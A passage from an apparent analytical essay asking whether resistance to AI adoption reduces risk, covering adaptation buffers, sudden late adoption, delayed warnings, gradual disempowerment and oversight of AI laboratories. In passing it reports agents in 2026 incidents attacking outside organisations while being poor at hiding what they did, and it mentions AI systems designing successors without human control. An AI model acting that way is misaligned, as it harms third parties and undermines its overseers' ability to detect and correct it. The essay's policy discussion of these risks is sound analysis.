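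The same check works for resistance. Suppose a bank's staff and committees delay its use of agents by a year. The risk of a criminal tricking the bank's agent into sending money is also delayed by a year, because the bank has no agent to trick. The bank's delay doesn't postpone the harm from an AI system that designs its own successor without human control. It may bring an attack on the bank's software closer, because the bank has also gone without AI tools for finding flaws in that software.

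### Whether people use the time

Extra time helps only if people use it. Amodei writes that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended.

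Toner makes a similar case for defence against misuse. She calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this period to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She warns that this takes large, urgent projects and may still fail if AI advances very fast. She says her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems themselves taking over.

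Ordinary resistance does not lengthen this buffer, which starts when a leading laboratory builds the capability and ends when criminals can get it cheaply. Office workers who ignore Copilot change neither date. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer through targeted limits on access to new models and better forecasts of what they will soon be able to do. Resistance does allow more time for adaptation where deployment depends on ordinary users, as with agents in firms and AI in public services.

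*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Suppose two hospitals each put off using an AI diagnosis tool for two years. One tests it on past cases, finds that it does badly on children, and requires doctors to check those results. The other leaves the request in a committee's inbox. Both would report the same delay in a survey, but only the first has reduced the harm to expect when it starts using the tool.

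Much of the resistance to bundled AI looks more like the second hospital. A person who ignores an assistant is not preparing for anything, and neither is a firm waiting for its March budget meeting. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object when keeping things as they are becomes the goal, as in opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of preparation, such as tests, new rules or trained staff, before reducing a risk estimate because deployment is late.

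The Epic sepsis tool shows why caution is still useful in critical services. A hospital could learn of its faults only by using it on real patients, and a slow rollout limits how many patients are affected before somebody notices. Regulators can also make rules in response to a failure, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. They introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts. People can learn from such failures with less harm when only a few institutions have adopted a system.

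### Sudden adoption later

AI keeps improving while people refuse to use it, so a long delay can end in a jump in use. Anthropic thinks the world is still early in adopting today's models and would see major changes even if models stopped improving now. Customers can adopt AI quickly once they decide to. Microsoft reported that the number of businesses that had given Copilot to most of their office staff grew by nearly 75% in one quarter of 2026.

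Suppose that, without resistance, the share of an industry's firms that rely on agents would rise from 10% to 60% over five years, or 10 percentage points a year. If resistance holds the share at 10% for three years and then collapses, and the industry still reaches 60% on time, the share rises by 25 points a year. A regulator that can inspect 15% of firms a year could keep up with the gradual path but would fall far behind on the delayed one. Firms adopting after the delay would also be handing their systems to much more capable agents without any experience of supervising weaker ones.

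Such a jump could follow if a competitor cut its prices, a vendor withdrew the old way of working, or an insurer started to approve agents. A long delay followed by a near-instant jump is unlikely in organisations that have to rebuild everything first, since SAP's customers took years to move even under a deadline. It is more plausible for an agent that handles a whole process and needs little from the staff.

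Resistance that turns a steady rise in AI adoption into a late, steep one could make people less safe, even though it delays adoption at the average firm. A safety forecast should therefore include the fastest rate at which adoption rises, as well as the date it reaches some level.

### Fewer warnings

Slower adoption also delays the discovery of faults. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous kind of mistake once in a million tasks. If customers give it 10 million tasks a month, it makes about ten such mistakes a month, and somebody will probably report one. If resistance cuts use by 30%, it still makes about seven. In a specialised field with only 50,000 tasks a month, the first mistake takes 20 months to appear on average, and a 30% cut in use extends that to almost 29. Resistance therefore delays warnings little where use is heavy, and much more in the small, critical fields where a warning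 would be most useful.

Customers are valuable observers because the developer does not control them. Kwon and Casper list user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors among the signals that public products produce. Systems used only inside a company produce none of these. If weak demand led a laboratory to sell less and keep more of its best systems for internal use, the public would lose these signals about them, and the systems would be no safer.

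The incidents of 2026 suggest that warnings can also come from testing. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. But the agents had attacked outside organisations, which probably made the incidents much harder to keep quiet. An agent that misbehaved only inside its developer's own network might attract no attention.

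### Reliance as a risk in itself

Some people think widespread reliance on AI is itself dangerous, even if no agent ever misbehaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small shifts, without any single leap in AI capability. Institutions currently give some weight to people's interests because they need people to work and make decisions. If AI replaces that work and judgement in one area after another, institutions may stop serving people, and people will have fewer ways to correct them.

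Resistance can reduce this risk. A town council that keeps human planners, for example, still has people who understand its decisions and can object to them. But an individual's refusal has little effect, because someone who never uses an assistant can still have a bank, an employer and a tax office that run on AI. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and major social changes, which individual refusal cannot achieve.

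How far institutions eventually adopt AI matters more here than how fast they do it. A two-year delay in relying on AI puts off the loss of human influence by two years, while a lasting decision to keep humans in charge of courts or elections could prevent part of it. Such decisions may be hard to maintain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If it does, the cost of keeping humans in a job will rise every year, so an institution's refusal to use AI today is weak evidence of what it will do in 2035.

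### Lost revenue and training budgets

Customers might slow the laboratories indirectly by giving them less money to spend on training, but only customers who cancel, downgrade or never buy reduce the vendor's income. Those who ignore a bundled feature still pay for it, and they leave the vendor with more computing power that it could use for research.

The sums are also small for the largest companies. Copilot's 30 million seats would bring in at most $2.7 billion a quarter at list price. Losing a third of them would cost Microsoft at most $0.9 billion a quarter, about 2% of the $41 billion it spent on data centres, chips and other capital goods in the quarter to June 2026. By then its commercial customers had also signed contracts worth $678 billion in future revenue, with an average length of 2.3 years, so many who lose interest in AI will go on paying for some time.

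A customer who leaves Copilot for Claude or ChatGPT moves money from one AI developer to another, and may well send more of it to a company that trains leading models. The argument that lost sales slow AI development is stronger for developers that depend on selling AI, if customers turn away from all AI. Investors might then pay for fewer and smaller training runs. But a smaller budget does not delay dangerous capabilities one for one, as the estimate for Anthropic's six-week pause shows.

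### Forecasting the laboratory route

Customers hardly affect what happens inside AI laboratories, so forecasters need other evidence about the work there. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They suggest revising any forecast of slow progress if AI systems automate more than half of that research. Laboratories can measure this best, and outsiders who infer it from indirect signs will be much less accurate.

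California's and New York's laws on frontier AI give outsiders some help. According to Kwon and Casper, both explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of the risks. But the laws apply to models that companies use "extensively", without defining the word, and neither provides for independent checks of what a company reports.

Outside evaluators could fill part of that gap. In his first essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they could report incidents and check the company's safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that this work had begun by late November. It also proposes making such access a legal requirement and limiting how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Forecasters would learn far more about this route from evaluators' reports than from any survey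 of Copilot users.
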